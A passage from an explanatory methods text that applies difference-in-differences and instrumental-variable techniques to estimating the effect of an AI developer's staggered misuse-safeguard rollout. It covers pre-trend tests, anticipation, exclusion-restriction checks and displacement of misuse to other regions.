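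Judgement still matters when every estimate lies within the bands. In Miyaji's study of British schooling, neither schooling nor earnings showed a significant difference in trend before the 1947 reform, which Miyaji takes as support for parallel trends. But relative earnings in Britain tended to rise before the reform. If that rise continued afterwards, it inflated the estimated return to schooling, so it probably deserved more weight than its lack of statistical significance suggests.

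Graphs of these results can also mislead, because some programs plot month-to-month changes before the launch but changes from the last pre-launch month after it. Suppose the safeguard does nothing, and harm in the early regions rises by 3 events a month relative to the late ones throughout. Measured against the last month before launch, the points are −6, −3 and 0 before it and +3 and +6 after it, which form a straight line. The mixed graph shows +3 and +3 before the launch, then +3 and +6, so harm seems to start climbing only after the launch. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, cautions against reading the two kinds of graph in the same way.

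### Three possible histories

In the running example, harm fell from 40 to 31 in the early regions and rose from 30 to 33 in the late ones, while the rollout raised coverage by 60 percentage points. Suppose the developer also has data for two earlier months, and harm in the late regions was 30 in both. The table shows three possible histories for the early regions.

| Early regions, last three months before launch | Check | What would have happened without the safeguard | Predicted rate | Rollout effect | Exposure effect |
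|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | Passes | The same rise of 3 as in the late regions | 43 | −12 | −20 |
| 34, 37, 40 | Fails | The earlier rise of 3 a month continues as well | 46 | −15 | −25 |
| 30, 30, 40 | Fails | The spike disappears | 33 | −2 | −3.3 |

With a steady 40 events a month before the rollout, the early regions had 10 more than the late regions in every month. A test for equal levels would reject this design, but difference-in-differences does not require equal levels. The constant gap supports the original estimate of −20.

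If harm in the early regions was rising from 34 to 40 before the rollout, the original estimate probably understates the safeguard's effect. Without the safeguard, harm there might have reached 46, which would make the exposure effect (31 − 46) ÷ 0.60 = −25. This correction assumes that harm would have kept rising at the same pace. The failed check still shows that the regions were not on parallel paths, even if a developer is tempted to ignore it because the correction makes its safeguard look better.

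The jump from 30 to 40 is the most serious case. It suggests that the developer chose these regions because harm had just spiked, and spikes often fade even without a safeguard. Labour economists call the reverse pattern Ashenfelter's dip. People who enrol in job training have often just had an unusually bad spell, so their earnings would have recovered somewhat even without the training.

How much the estimate changes depends on how much of the spike would have lasted. If a share p of the extra 10 events would have remained in the month after launch, then:

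exposure effect = [−12 + 10 × (1 − p)] ÷ 0.60

This gives −20 if the whole spike would have lasted, about −12 if half would have, and −3.3 if none would have. With p = 0, comparing early with late regions after the launch also gives the right rollout effect, 31 − 33 = −2, because the error comes from subtracting an unusual baseline month.

A delay between choosing the regions and launching the safeguard can reduce the error caused by a temporary spike in harm and make the spike easier to detect. Fenaroli models a programme that selects people based on a temporary shock, a fixed share of which remains each period. If half of a 10-event spike remains each month and the launch follows immediately, harm falls by an extra 5 events the next month, which the estimate wrongly includes in the safeguard's effect. If the developer waits a month, that fall happens before the launch, where the check can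 detect it, and the extra fall after the launch is only 2.5 events.

### Why passing is weak evidence

Tests on noisy pre-launch data can easily miss a trend large enough to matter. Suppose each comparison with the last pre-launch month has a standard error of 3 events, so the estimated rollout effect of −12 is four standard errors from zero. Suppose also that harm in the early regions was already falling by 3 events a month relative to the late ones. With two earlier months to test, and independent errors from month to month, the usual 5% tests would miss this trend about 45% of the time. If the trend continued, it would account for 3 events of the estimated 12-event reduction in the first month after launch, and by the fourth month it would produce an apparent effect of −12 on its own.

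In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth (2022) shows that published research has this problem. He found 70 papers in three leading economics journals that plotted effects by period, and could analyse 12 of them in detail. None of the 12 discussed how large a pre-existing trend its data could rule out. He then simulated trends that the papers' own tests would detect 80% of the time. The resulting bias was often about as large as the effect the paper had reported, and sometimes larger. For trends that the tests would detect half the time, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time in the worst case.

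The simulations' sample may contain too many weak tests, because journals may prefer papers with insignificant pre-existing trends. The main results also assume that trends are straight lines, and a trend that accelerates is even harder to detect. If a new method of misuse adds 1, 2 and 4 events in the three months before the launch and 8 in the month after, the monthly increases before the launch are only 1 and 2, while the increase at launch, which biases the estimate, is 4.

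Proceeding only when the check passes can increase the bias. Suppose again that relative harm is falling by 3 events a month and the safeguard does nothing, so the true rates in the last two pre-launch months are 43 and 40. The study is most likely to pass if chance makes the two measured rates similar, for instance by making the last month's rate too high. That month is also the baseline for the safeguard's effect, so a high reading makes the later fall look larger. With one earlier month to test and a standard error of 3, the average bias is −3 events across all studies and about −3.4 among those that pass.

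Roth proves that passing a pre-trends test worsens the bias whenever the difference in trends keeps moving in one direction and the estimates have equal variances and equal positive correlations. In his simulations of trends that the tests would detect half the time, the extra bias was up to 103% of the original bias for the first period after treatment and up to 48% for the average over all periods. If parallel trends hold, passing an ordinary two-sided test creates no bias.

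This matters most to a developer that studies many safeguards and reports only the studies that pass. This selection removes some bad studies, but the bad ones that pass may be more biased, on average, than the bad ones overall. Whether reported results become more accurate overall depends on how many studies were bad and how well the check detects them. The developer should report every study, including those that failed.

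More pre-rollout data usually help. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, ten earlier periods give the test more power than a few, and are more reassuring because a difference in trends had more time to emerge. But old data are little help if the developer chose regions by their latest harm rates, because five years of flat rates would not show how a spike that began last month would have developed without the safeguard.

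Before launching the safeguard, a developer can use Roth's R package pretrends to calculate which trends the pre-rollout check is likely to detect. The package also handles curved trends, so the developer can enter the pattern that worries it most, such as a method of misuse that spreads faster each month.

### Equivalence tests

An ordinary check assumes that trends are parallel unless the data show otherwise, so it is easier to pass with noisier data. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the trends are close to parallel. The developer first decides how large a difference in trends it can tolerate, and passes only if the data rule out anything larger. Roth cites Bilinski and Hatfield for an approach of this kind, and Rambachan and Roth also cite Dette and Schumann.

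In the usual version at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie within the tolerance. Suppose the developer would extend the safeguard if it prevented at least 6 events, and the estimate is 12. For the first month after launch, the developer can then tolerate a difference in trends of up to 6 events a month. If the measured difference is zero with a standard error of 3, the 90% interval runs from about −4.9 to 4.9, and the study passes the check.

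The requirement is much stricter over longer periods. A difference of 1.5 events a month accumulates to 6 by the fourth month, so the tolerance for a four-month effect is only 1.5 a month. Even if the measured difference were zero, the standard error would have to be about 0.9 or less to pass. A study that easily passes the ordinary check may therefore not support a claim about effects after four months.

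Equivalence tests are an improvement because imprecise data no longer count as good evidence. But they still cover only the period before the rollout, and Roth warns that considering the size of pre-existing trends does not remove the distortion caused by continuing with the analysis only if the test passes.

### Bounding the error instead of passing or failing

In Rambachan and Roth's method, which has no pass-or-fail step, the researcher states how much the trends could have differed after the launch without the safeguard, given how much they differed before it. The researcher then calculates the range of effects consistent with that assumption.

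One version limits the difference in trends in any month after the launch to at most M times the largest monthly difference before it. M = 1 is a natural starting point when the study has similar numbers of months before and after. Another version lets the monthly difference change by at most B events from one month to the next, so B = 0 means that the earlier trend continues in a straight line.

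The table applies both versions to the three histories, ignoring sampling error. It shows the rollout effect in the first month after launch, using the smallest value of B that each history allows.

| Early regions before launch | Relative size, M = 1 | Limited bend, smallest possible B |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | −12 | −12 (B = 0) |
| 34, 37, 40 | −15 to −9 | −15 (B = 0) |
| 30, 30, 40 | −22 to −2 | −32 to −12 (B = 10) |

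With the steady climb, the safeguard still appears to reduce harm as long as M is below 4, because 4 × 3 = 12. To reject this conclusion, a critic would have to argue that the trends differed at least four times as much after the launch as they ever had before. With the spike, the conclusion fails once M reaches 1.2, which is easy to imagine.

Limiting the bend works poorly for the spike. If the spike would have vanished, the correct effect is −2, but the range of −32 to −12 excludes it because going from a rise of 10 to a fall of 10 is a bend of 20. This method is much better suited to a trend that builds slowly, such as growth in the number of teenage users.

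For situations like Ashenfelter's dip, Rambachan and Roth suggest restricting the direction of the rebound and its size relative to the earlier shock. If harm would have fallen back by between 0 and the full 10 events, the rollout effect lies between −12 and −2. Dividing by the first stage of 0.60 gives an exposure effect between −20 and −3.3.

Knowing what else changed on launch day, and whether it raised or lowered harm, can also narrow the range, though this reasoning doesn't use the pre-rollout data. If the early regions also received a new model that makes misuse easier, the model probably raised harm, so the safeguard prevented at least as much harm as estimated. If they instead received a public warning, which probably lowered harm, the safeguard prevented at most the estimated amount.

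Real harm rates are never perfectly flat, so in practice the range would not shrink to a single number as it does for 40, 40, 40. The confidence intervals that Rambachan and Roth propose include the uncertainty about the earlier trends, so noisier data produce wider intervals. Their R package HonestDiD computes them. The ranges also widen over time. With M = 1 and a largest earlier difference of 3 events, the possible error is 3 events in the first month but 12 by the fourth. The data may therefore support a claim about the effect in the first month but not in the fourth.

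### When people know the safeguard is coming

Anticipation is a further difficulty because it can look exactly like a difference in trends. Suppose the developer announces the safeguard a month before launch, and the pre-launch harm rates in the early regions are 42, 43 and then 40, while the late regions stay at 30. The fall from 43 to 40 has at least two possible explanations, anticipation and a difference in trends, and they call for opposite corrections.

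People in the early regions may have given up on misuse as soon as they heard about the rollout. Without the rollout, harm would then have stayed at 43 before rising by 3 to 46, as in the late regions, so the rollout effect is 31 − 46 = −15. Or harm may have started falling for an unrelated reason that would have lasted another month. The rate without the safeguard would then have been 40 + 3 − 3 = 40, so the effect is 31 − 40 = −9.

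Fenaroli expresses this in a formula that applies to both cases:

rollout effect = difference-in-differences estimate + anticipation effect − difference in trends

The anticipation effect is the change in harm that the coming launch caused in the month before it. The difference in trends refers to the month after the launch. Here, either the anticipation effect is −3 and the difference in trends is 0, or the anticipation effect is 0 and the difference in trends is −3. Pre-rollout harm rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, so Fenaroli places limits on both quantities and calculates the range of safeguard effects consistent with those limits.

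The announcement date helps to set those limits. Nobody could have reacted before the announcement, so the earlier change of +1, from 42 to 43, must reflect a difference in trends. If such differences never exceeded 1 event a month in either direction, before or after the launch, the observed fall of 3 implies that anticipation alone caused a fall of between 2 and 4 events. The rollout effect then lies between −12 − 4 − 1 = −17 and −12 − 2 + 1 = −13. Ruling out anticipation and using M = 1 would have given a wider range, −15 to −9, because the trends would have had to differ by more to explain the fall. Moving the baseline to the month before the announcement, as Miyaji proposes, gives −15, but that assumes parallel trends from then on and attributes the whole fall to anticipation.

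Allowing for anticipation can also weaken a result. Fenaroli's main example is Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug benefit that became law in December 2003 and took effect in January 2006. The analysis compares drug spending among people aged 65 to 70 with spending among those aged 60 to 64. If nobody anticipated the benefit, the conclusion that it raised spending holds as long as M is below about 1.97. But some people probably postponed purchases until coverage began, which lowered spending in 2005 and exaggerated the later rise. If anticipation is in the range that the announcement date suggests, the limit on M drops to between about 1 and 1.6, so the conclusion still holds up reasonably well but with less room for error.

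The announcement date is less useful if people learned about the change gradually. Fenaroli's other example is a New York City school funding reform that followed years of litigation. The claim being tested is that the reform reduced the number of private schools within a mile of a public school by less than 0.1, or about 3%. Without anticipation, this claim holds for M up to 1.3. If private schools had already responded by up to 30% of the eventual effect, the limit falls to 0.52. The claim is fragile because M could plausibly have been above 1, since the financial crisis hit soon after the reform and may have affected neighbourhoods differently. A safeguard that the press had been discussing for months would raise the same problem.

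Regions that get the safeguard late may also react to its announcement. Fenaroli's method for staggered rollouts therefore uses comparison groups that never receive the treatment, and would need to be extended to regions that are still waiting for it. If the announcement deters the same amount of misuse everywhere, harm falls equally in early and late regions and the check passes. The estimate then includes only the launch's additional effect, not the harm the announcement prevented.

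## Testing whether the rollout affected harm in other ways

On the day a safeguard launches, the developer may also update the model, tighten its usage policy or add moderators in the same regions. News of the launch may deter some misusers and attract others, and a new law may take effect the same month. All of these can change harm without changing coverage, and several happened together when X restricted Grok's images in January 2026. Most begin on launch day or later, so researchers can detect them only with evidence from after the launch.

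| Change | How it affects harm | Where else its effect should appear |
|---|---|---|
| New model in the same regions | It refuses more requests, or fewer | Accounts that get the model but not the safeguard |
| More moderators | They ban misusers they find themselves | Harms the safeguard does not target |
| Publicity | It deters misusers or gives them ideas | The weeks between announcement and activation |
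| New law | Misusers fear prosecution | Other products in the same regions |

Strictly speaking, a change that comes with the rollout violates the exclusion restriction, while an unrelated law violates parallel trends. Both distort the estimate in the same way, and most of the tests below can't show which one occurred.

Randomizing the rollout order would make the regions comparable but would not stop other things from changing at the launch. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) describes a similar problem. Random assignment raised the main measure of placement by about 88 percentage points, but some refugees would have counted as untreated under either assignment. Their assignment still changed which canton they lived in, which could affect their chances of finding work. Similarly, a user who stays uncovered by the safeguard may still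 get a new model at the launch.

Data on harm and coverage alone reveal only extreme violations. Imbens notes that the assumptions have a few testable consequences when the outcome, exposure and instrument are all yes-or-no variables. One is that the rollout effect cannot exceed the first stage, which rules out almost nothing for a harm that occurs in 40 of every 100,000 conversations. Another is that the compliers' harm rates cannot be negative. In the running example, those rates were 30 without the safeguard and 10 with it. The check would fail only if other changes added more than 18 events in uncovered conversations or removed more than 6 from covered ones.

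Researchers therefore often argue for the exclusion restriction instead of testing it, and the argument can be circular. For example, Miyaji reanalyses the study of female police officers and calls the restriction plausible on the grounds that affirmative action plans affected killings only by raising the share of women officers, which is what the restriction assumes.

### How a direct effect distorts the estimate

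The direct effect is the part of the rollout effect that does not come from coverage, in events per 100,000 conversations. The rollout effect is then the first stage times the true exposure effect, plus the direct effect. Dividing by the first stage gives:

estimate = true exposure effect + direct effect ÷ first stage

In the running example, the estimate is −20 and the first stage is 0.60. If extra moderators prevented 3 events per 100,000 conversations, the direct effect is −3 and the true exposure effect is −20 + 3 ÷ 0.60 = −15. If the direct effect were −12, it would explain the whole estimate and the safeguard would have prevented nothing. If publicity attracted misusers and added 3 events, the true exposure effect would be −25. With a first stage of only 0.20, a direct effect of −3 would shift the estimate by 15 instead of 5.

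Published research suggests that such errors are common. In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) replicated 67 articles containing 70 instrumental-variable designs. The instrumented estimate was larger than the ordinary regression estimate in 68 of the designs, and at least five times as large in 24, even though researchers usually use an instrument because they fear the ordinary estimate is too large. The gap tended to be widest where the first stage was weakest, but only in studies whose instrument was not randomized, which suggests that many of those instruments were invalid. Measurement error, differences in effects between people and selective publication may explain part of the pattern.

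A developer can make the same comparison. In the running example, the early regions after the launch have 7 harmful events in covered conversations and 24 in uncovered ones per 100,000 total conversations. Since 65% of conversations are covered, the harm rates are about 11 per 100,000 covered conversations and 69 per 100,000 uncovered ones, a difference of −58. The instrumented estimate of −20 is much smaller in magnitude, as one would expect if determined misusers avoid coverage. An instrumented estimate larger in magnitude than −58 would be reason to suspect a direct effect of the rollout.

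### Users the safeguard cannot cover

Even in the early regions, the safeguard cannot cover some people, such as users of business accounts that the developer has exempted or speakers of a language the classifier does not support. If the rollout affects harm only through coverage, the harm rate among such people should change by the same amount in early and late regions.

Suppose the running example's figures describe only consumer accounts, and the developer has exempted business accounts everywhere. Harm among business accounts falls by 2 events per 100,000 conversations in the early regions and rises by 1 in the late ones. Since the safeguard doesn't cover business accounts, the difference of −3 cannot come from their own coverage. If the same cause also lowered harm among consumer accounts by 3, the exposure effect is −15.

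*Beyond plausibly exogenous* (van Kippersluis and Rietveld, 2018) sets out two main conditions for the test. The first is that the direct effect is the same in both groups. Business users may never see the publicity, and moderators may not review their accounts, so finding no change among them would not rule out a direct effect on other users. The second is that neither the instrument nor the outcome determines who is in which group. People who refuse to update their app are a poor choice because they may include determined misusers, and more misusers may refuse after the launch. The developer should at least use pre-launch records to fix who is in each group.

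Van Kippersluis and Rietveld consider the test most convincing in people who could not have been affected, rather than in people who are unaffected because of a choice they made. One of their examples is a study that uses genetic variants as instruments for prostate cancer. Women cannot get the disease, so any association between the variants and women's health must arise in another way.

The test can change a result a great deal, as van Kippersluis and Rietveld found when they replicated a study of Catholic high schools by Altonji, Elder and Taber. The instrument was whether a student was Catholic. The instrumented estimates suggested that attending a Catholic high school raised the chance of graduating by 25 percentage points and of going to college by 41. But they also looked at students who were in public schools in eighth grade, almost none of whom went on to a Catholic high school.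 Among these students, being Catholic was still associated with a 3.6-point higher chance of graduating and a 5.2-point higher chance of going to college. Correcting for these direct effects of being Catholic reduced the two estimates to 1 and 6 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

The same data cast some doubt on the correction. Among the remaining students, being Catholic raised attendance at a Catholic high school by 44 points but lowered college attendance by 1.8 points. If the direct effect of 5.2 points applied to them too, Catholic high schools would have lowered their chance of going to college by (1.8 + 5.2) ÷ 0.44, or about 16 points. It seems more likely that the direct effect differed between the two groups, which would make the corrected estimates unreliable too.

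### Harms the safeguard does not target

*Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), a checklist for assessing empirical studies, includes tests on outcomes that the treatment should not affect. Fraud might be such an outcome for a safeguard against sexualized images. If the developer added moderators in the early regions who also deal with fraud, fraud should fall there relative to the late regions. The test works only if the suspected change, here the added moderators, affects both harms and the safeguard affects only sexualized images.

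Danieli and colleagues describe a similar test in research on teachers. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff wanted to know whether good teachers raise test scores or move to schools that are already improving. They checked whether a good teacher's arrival coincided with better scores in subjects the teacher did not teach. They focused on middle schools because elementary school teachers teach several subjects, so their other subjects would not be valid controls.

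Misusers who switch between harms invalidate a control in the same way. If people who can no longer make sexualized images turn to fraud, fraud rises in the early regions even though the exclusion restriction holds for images. Bans lower fraud instead, because someone banned over images can no longer use the same account for fraud. These errors can also hide a real problem. For example, if moderators prevent 2 cases of fraud and switching adds 2, the test finds no change. Before the launch, the developer should check how often the same accounts commit both harms and choose a control with little overlap.

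A fall in fraud also does not show how much to subtract from the estimate for images. If the moderators reduced fraud from 20 to 18 events per 100,000 conversations, the amount to subtract could be 2 events, or it could be 10% of the 43 image events expected without the safeguard, which is 4.3 events.

To check for the effect of a new law, a better control is the same harm on another of the developer's products that never received the safeguard. This control fails if misusers move to that product.

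### Announcement and activation dates

A developer can measure the effect of publicity if it announces the safeguard some weeks before switching it on. During those weeks, publicity may change harm in the early regions, but coverage should stay the same. This works only if people in the late regions do not react to the same news and nothing else changes in the early regions at the time.

Moving the baseline back to before the announcement gives only the combined effect of the announcement and the safeguard. To separate the two effects, the developer has to keep both the announcement date and the rollout date in the analysis.

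Publicity may also affect harm differently before and after activation. Suppose the announcement raises harm by 2 events before activation, because misusers rush to use the product while they still can, but publicity alone lowers harm by 3 events after activation. Using +2 as the direct effect would change the estimate from −20 to about −23, when the correct figure is −15.

An outage can help separate the safeguard's effect from that of other changes. If a fault switches off the safeguard in the early regions for a week, the moderators and the new law are still in place. Harm should rise by about 12 events if the safeguard caused the whole reduction, and by about 9 if other changes caused 3 of those 12. But people who do not notice the outage may stay deterred, which would make the safeguard look less effective than it was.

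Gradual app updates also help separate the direct effect from the exposure effect, because coverage grows over several weeks while a policy change applies to everyone at once. Suppose harm is 4.5 events lower when coverage has risen by 10 percentage points, and 12 lower when it has risen by 60. The last 50 points reduced harm by 7.5 events, so the exposure effect is −7.5 ÷ 0.50 = −15. Coverage accounts for 1.5 of the first 4.5 events, which leaves a direct effect of −3. This assumes that the direct effect is constant and that the safeguard works equally well on people who update early and late. The second assumption is doubtful if misusers put off updating.

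### Measuring the side effect itself

The developer can also test whether the rollout changed the suspected side effect, for example by counting moderators' bans or press articles in each region. Danieli and colleagues describe a similar test from research on how family size affects mothers' work. The instrument was whether the first two children were the same sex, which makes some parents more likely to have a third. But same-sex siblings can also share clothes, and the savings might affect whether a mother works, so Rosenzweig and Wolpin checked whether the instrument was related to spending on clothing.

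*Mediation Analysis for Count and Zero-Inflated Count Data without Sequential Ignorability* (2016) proposes a test of this kind but warns that the test cannot detect every violation. If bans did not increase, the rollout did not affect harm through extra bans, but it might still have done so through publicity.

If the side effect did change, the developer still has to check whether it affected harm. For example, press coverage will probably increase at launch, but misusers may not read it. The developer can test this with a negative control instrument, a variable that is related to the suspected route but should be unrelated to the outcome once the real instrument is held fixed. Danieli and colleagues prove that if the variable is still associated with the outcome, the design violates outcome independence or the exclusion restriction.

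Their main example is Nunn and Qian's study of whether American food aid causes conflict. The study uses American wheat production as its instrument, but the weather might affect both wheat and conflict. Orange production can serve as a negative control because it depends on similar weather, but oranges are not used as food aid. Oranges could still be associated with conflict in a valid study, because good years for oranges tend to be good years for wheat, and wheat affects aid. The test therefore has to compare years with similar wheat production. Only 24% of the surveyed papers that used negative control instruments reported holding the real instrument fixed.

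The same mistake is easy to make with a rollout. Suppose a region averages 2 press articles a month before the rollout reaches it and 10 afterwards, while harm falls by 12 events. A regression of harm on articles alone would estimate that each article prevented 1.5 events, even if nobody read them. The developer should instead compare regions the rollout has already reached, and test whether harm fell further where more articles appeared.

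Press coverage must also have no other link to harm. Journalists may write more where misuse is surging, and countries with more press coverage may have more people who update their apps. Either could make a valid design fail the test. It is better to use an event that happens to affect publicity, such as an election that pushes coverage of the launch out of the news.

Researchers can leave the real instrument out of the test only if it is unrelated to the control. Danieli and colleagues illustrate this with a study that uses past weather as the instrument to test whether crime in one period affects crime in the next. Bad weather may also postpone economic activity, which could affect later crime directly. Paydays shift economic activity too but are unrelated to the weather, so researchers can test whether paydays are associated with crime without holding the weather fixed.

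These tests need a lot of data because, if the control closely follows the rollout, it varies little once the rollout is held fixed. With a dozen regions, a developer would probably miss even a large effect of publicity.

### Including an unaffected group in the estimate

The estimate can also use the business accounts. Miyaji (2025), in *Triple Instrumented Difference-in-Differences*, calculates one difference-in-differences for people the rollout targets and another for people it does not, then subtracts the second from the first. Doing this for both harm and coverage, then dividing the harm result by the coverage result, gives the exposure effect.

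| Change in harm rate | Early regions | Late regions | Early minus late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer accounts | −9 | +3 | −12 |
| Business accounts | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| Consumer minus business | −7 | +2 | −9 |

Coverage of business accounts does not change, so the denominator is still 0.60 and the exposure effect is −9 ÷ 0.60 = −15.

Miyaji takes the idea from studies such as one by Deschênes and colleagues on air pollution and deaths. They studied an emissions-trading programme that applied only in some American states and only from May to September, so they could compare summer with winter as well as participating states with others.

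The method replaces parallel trends with an assumption called common acceleration. This means that, without the rollout, the gaps in harm and coverage between consumer and business accounts would each have changed by the same amount in early and late regions. Harm may grow faster in the early regions, as long as the extra growth is the same for both kinds of account. The developer can check whether this held in the period before the launch.

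Miyaji still assumes the exclusion restriction. The effect of a new law or a larger moderation team cancels out only if it changes harm by the same number of events, not the same percentage, among consumer and business accounts. The effect of a warning shown only to consumers does not cancel out. Suppose new enforcement lowers harm by 10%, from 43 to 38.7 events among consumer accounts and from 10 to 9 among business accounts. Subtracting the business accounts' change removes only 1 of the 4.3 events, and the other 3.3 are still counted as an effect of the safeguard.

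The estimate is also less precise. If the standard error is 3 events for the consumer accounts' −12 and 4 for the business accounts' −3, it is 5 for the difference of −9. The exposure effect of −15 then has a 95% confidence interval from about −31 to +1, compared with −30 to −10 for the original estimate of −20.

With several waves, Miyaji compares each wave with regions that never get the safeguard or, if there are none, with the last wave. Ordinary difference-in-differences often pools all the regions still waiting for the safeguard, but Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025) show in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* that pooling can cause bias here. Suppose two waiting waves are the same size, and harm rises by 6 for all accounts in the first but does not change in the second. Consumer accounts make up 75% of the first wave and 25% of the second, and the rest are business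 accounts. Consumer and business accounts change equally within each wave, but in the pooled data harm rises by 4.5 for consumer accounts and 1.5 for business accounts, a false difference of 3.

The solution is to compare with one waiting wave at a time, then combine the results. The R package triplediff does this for ordinary triple differences, so a developer could use it to estimate the numerator and the denominator. A single regression on all the data is riskier. According to *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023), it repeats the invalid comparisons of the usual two-way regression and adds new ones, and in some rollouts the invalid comparisons may outnumber the valid ones.

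### Setting a range for the direct effect

When the tests cannot rule out a direct effect, the developer can calculate how much its conclusion would change if there were one. Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, do this by replacing the assumption that the direct effect is zero with a range of values or a probability distribution.

Suppose the developer believes the direct effect is between −3 and 0, and the estimated exposure effect has a standard error of 5. The 95% confidence interval for the exposure effect is about −30 to −10 if there is no direct effect and about −25 to −5 if the direct effect is −3. Combining the intervals for all direct effects in that range gives about −30 to −5, so the safeguard still appears to reduce harm. If the developer instead describes its belief as a normal distribution with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate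 is −17.5, with an interval from about −28 to −7. The Stata command plausexog performs both calculations.

The range needs some basis in evidence. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld propose using the estimate from the unaffected group, but they allow for too little of its uncertainty. In one example, they estimate how the number of children affects Dutch mothers' working hours. The direct effect on the logarithm of hours, estimated from 22,548 mothers, was −0.012 with a standard error of 0.056. Their rule of thumb includes only about an eighth of this error. Including all of it would raise the standard error of the corrected result from 0.14 to about 0.87, too large for the result to be useful. A developer with few business accounts would have the same problem and should include the full error.

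The developer can also ask how large the direct effect would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Taylor and Wulff (2026), in *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models*, distinguish between an estimate that loses statistical significance and one that changes sign. In the running example, the estimate loses significance at a direct effect of about −6 events per 100,000 conversations and changes sign beyond −12. The developer can compare these figures with what it knows about the other changes. If the accounts banned by the extra moderators had been responsible for only 1 event per 100,000 conversations before the launch, the bans are unlikely to have prevented 6.

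Taylor and Wulff extend the method to probit regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, in their Stata and R package apexog. They recommend stating the direct effect as a change in probability, because probit has more than one internal scale and confusing these scales can make the interval too narrow or too wide.

We can also express the direct effect as a share of the rollout effect, as *Is being an only child harmful to psychological health?* (2020) does for its instrument, China's one-child policy. If other changes account for a quarter of the fall in harm, the exposure effect is a quarter smaller, −15 instead of −20, regardless of the size of the first stage. This version may be the easiest to discuss with people who know what else changed at the launch but not how many events those changes prevented.

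Violations of different assumptions can also add up. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) relaxes both the exclusion restriction and random assignment of the instrument in a single analysis. In its application to peer effects on viewing, a small relaxation of random assignment changed the conclusion. For a rollout, the developer can subtract both the direct effect and the difference in trends from the rollout effect, then divide by the first stage. If the direct effect is between −3 and 0 events and the difference in trends could have been between −3 and 3, the part of the rollout effect that comes from coverage is between −15 and −6. The exposure effect is then between −25 and −10, before allowing for sampling error.

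## Accounting for misuse that moves elsewhere

Every estimate so far has used the late regions to predict how harm would have developed without the safeguard. The prediction is sound only if the rollout in early regions doesn't change harm in late regions, a condition statisticians call the no-interference assumption. Users can easily break it. Someone in an early region can connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be somewhere else, or register a new account abroad. Others switch to another company's product, or hurry to finish before the safeguard arrives. These are all displacement, meaning misuse that moves instead of stopping.

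Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, point out that several influential recent papers on the method never mention this assumption, although their notation depends on it. Pre-rollout harm rates cannot test it, because most people have no reason to move until the safeguard is on. Randomizing the rollout order does not help either. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a 2006 result by Michael Sobel that interference distorts comparisons even in randomized experiments.

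### Three effects of one rollout

Suppose the early and late regions in the running example have the same number of conversations, and 2 of the 3 extra events in the late regions came from people evading the safeguard in the early ones. Without the rollout, harm would have risen by only 1 event per 100,000 conversations in both groups, to 41 in the early regions and 31 in the late ones. The safeguard therefore lowered the early regions' rate from 41 to 31, an effect of −10.

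Difference-in-differences gives −12 because it counts the displaced events twice, once when they leave the early regions and again when they raise the late regions' rate. Mealli and Viviens prove that, in general, the estimate equals the effect in the early regions minus the effect in the late ones, which here is −10 − 2 = −12.

| Where harm is counted | Effect per 100,000 early-region conversations |
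|---|---|
| Early regions | −10 |
| The whole product | −10 + 2 = −8 |
| The world | −8, plus whatever moved to other products |

The product has twice as many conversations as the early regions alone, so its overall harm rate falls by 4. With a first stage of 0.60, the exposure effect is about −17 if the developer counts harm in the early regions only, and about −13 if it counts harm across the whole product. The original estimate was −20.

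A regulator in an early region may care most about the −10, while the developer needs the −8 to judge what the rollout has achieved so far. Neither figure predicts the effect of a worldwide launch. Once the safeguard is on everywhere, the people behind the 2 displaced events can no longer switch to a region without it, so they must stop, find a way around the safeguard or leave the product.

We cannot tell from the data alone how much misuse moved. The same −12 could come from a safeguard that prevents nothing, if 6 events moved from the early regions to the late ones, where harm would otherwise have fallen by 3. If misuse moves only from early to late regions, and no more arrives than left, the effect in the early regions is between −12 and −6, and the effect on the product as a whole is between −12 and 0.

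The error is also larger when the comparison group is smaller. If the late regions had only a quarter as many conversations as the early ones, the same displaced events would raise their rate by 8, and the estimate would be −18. Displacement may therefore distort the estimates for later waves more, because the displaced misuse would be concentrated in the few regions still without the safeguard.

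Interference can also hide part of a safeguard's effect, as when news of the rollout deters people in the late regions too.

### Evidence on evasion of regional rules

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 shows how quickly people look for ways around a regional block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares Italy with a weighted combination of other countries. Italian searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day after the ban, then returned to normal over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, also rose and stayed higher. The searches may have faded because people found a tool that worked.

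*Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, estimates that the ban initially lowered productivity in Italy by 8.7%. Developers who used a VPN to evade the ban still counted as Italian, so any evasion would make this an underestimate of the effect on those who lost access. If a third of developers evaded the ban, the effect on the rest would have been about 13%. Evasion can bias an estimate in either direction, depending on whether the data assign evaders to where they live or where they appear to be.

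American age-verification laws provide better evidence on where people go. Since 2023, twenty-five states have required adult websites to check that visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest, blocked access in most of these states, while its competitors XVideos and XNXX ignored the laws. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) uses Google search data to estimate the laws' effects over three months. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Their 2025 preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, also reports that searches for Pornhub in Texas fell only after a court allowed the law to take effect and Pornhub left the state. This timing strengthens the case that the restrictions caused the fall.

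Adding these percentages does not give a net effect, because Google scales each search term to its own peak. Google also locates people by their internet address, so someone in Texas using a VPN may count as a searcher in a comparison state.

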